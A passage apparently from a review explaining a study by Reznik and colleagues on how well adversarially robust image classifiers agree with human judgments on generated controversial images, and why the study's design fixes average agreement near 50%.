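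Sixty people chose between the two categories for these images, with no time limit, and each image received ten judgments. The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority vote of the other people who saw the same image matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way.

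Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the images. On every image, one classifier's label is lion and the other's is race car, so a person's answer must agree with exactly one of them. The two agreement rates for any pair of classifiers therefore add to 100%. Since each classifier was tested on the same number of images, the average over all four must be 50%, however well the classifiers match people on ordinary photographs.

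But the design didn't force each classifier to agree with people about 50% of the time. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's own probabilities, with a realistic amount of variation. That classifier agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The result with real people therefore shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, and that all of them make confident errors on images that people classify consistently. It reveals little about how common such errors are.

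Images designed for other classifiers give a fairer estimate of how often a classifier agrees with people. When Reznik and colleagues scored each of the four classifiers only on images designed to make two of the others disagree, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

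This 14-point gap is the more useful number, but it probably still exaggerates the difference on typical images. Robust classifiers may share some of their errors, so an image that misleads one is more likely to mislead another. People would presumably agree less on images chosen to divide them, but nobody searched for such images. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual observers may have vulnerabilities of their own that no experiment can yet target.

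The study did not include standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people. In an earlier experiment with small, simple images, Golan and colleagues found that people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard one disagreed. Among the 17 additional classifiers, neither accuracy on clean images nor accuracy under attack predicted agreement with people. Feather and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Adversarial training helps, but among robust networks, greater robustness doesn't bring a clear further gain.

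These findings are compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo produced. Adversarial training trains a network's responses to images close to photographs, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo stayed within an l2 distance of 30 from their starting images. The generated images had no such limit, and the training provides no direct guidance about category boundaries far from any photograph. The type of training may also matter, because Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that networks trained with an l-infinity budget were significantly worse at steering people's percepts than those trained with an l2 budget. Reznik and colleagues tested only l-infinity networks, while the experiments that changed the activity of IT neurons used l2 networks, which might agree with people somewhat better.
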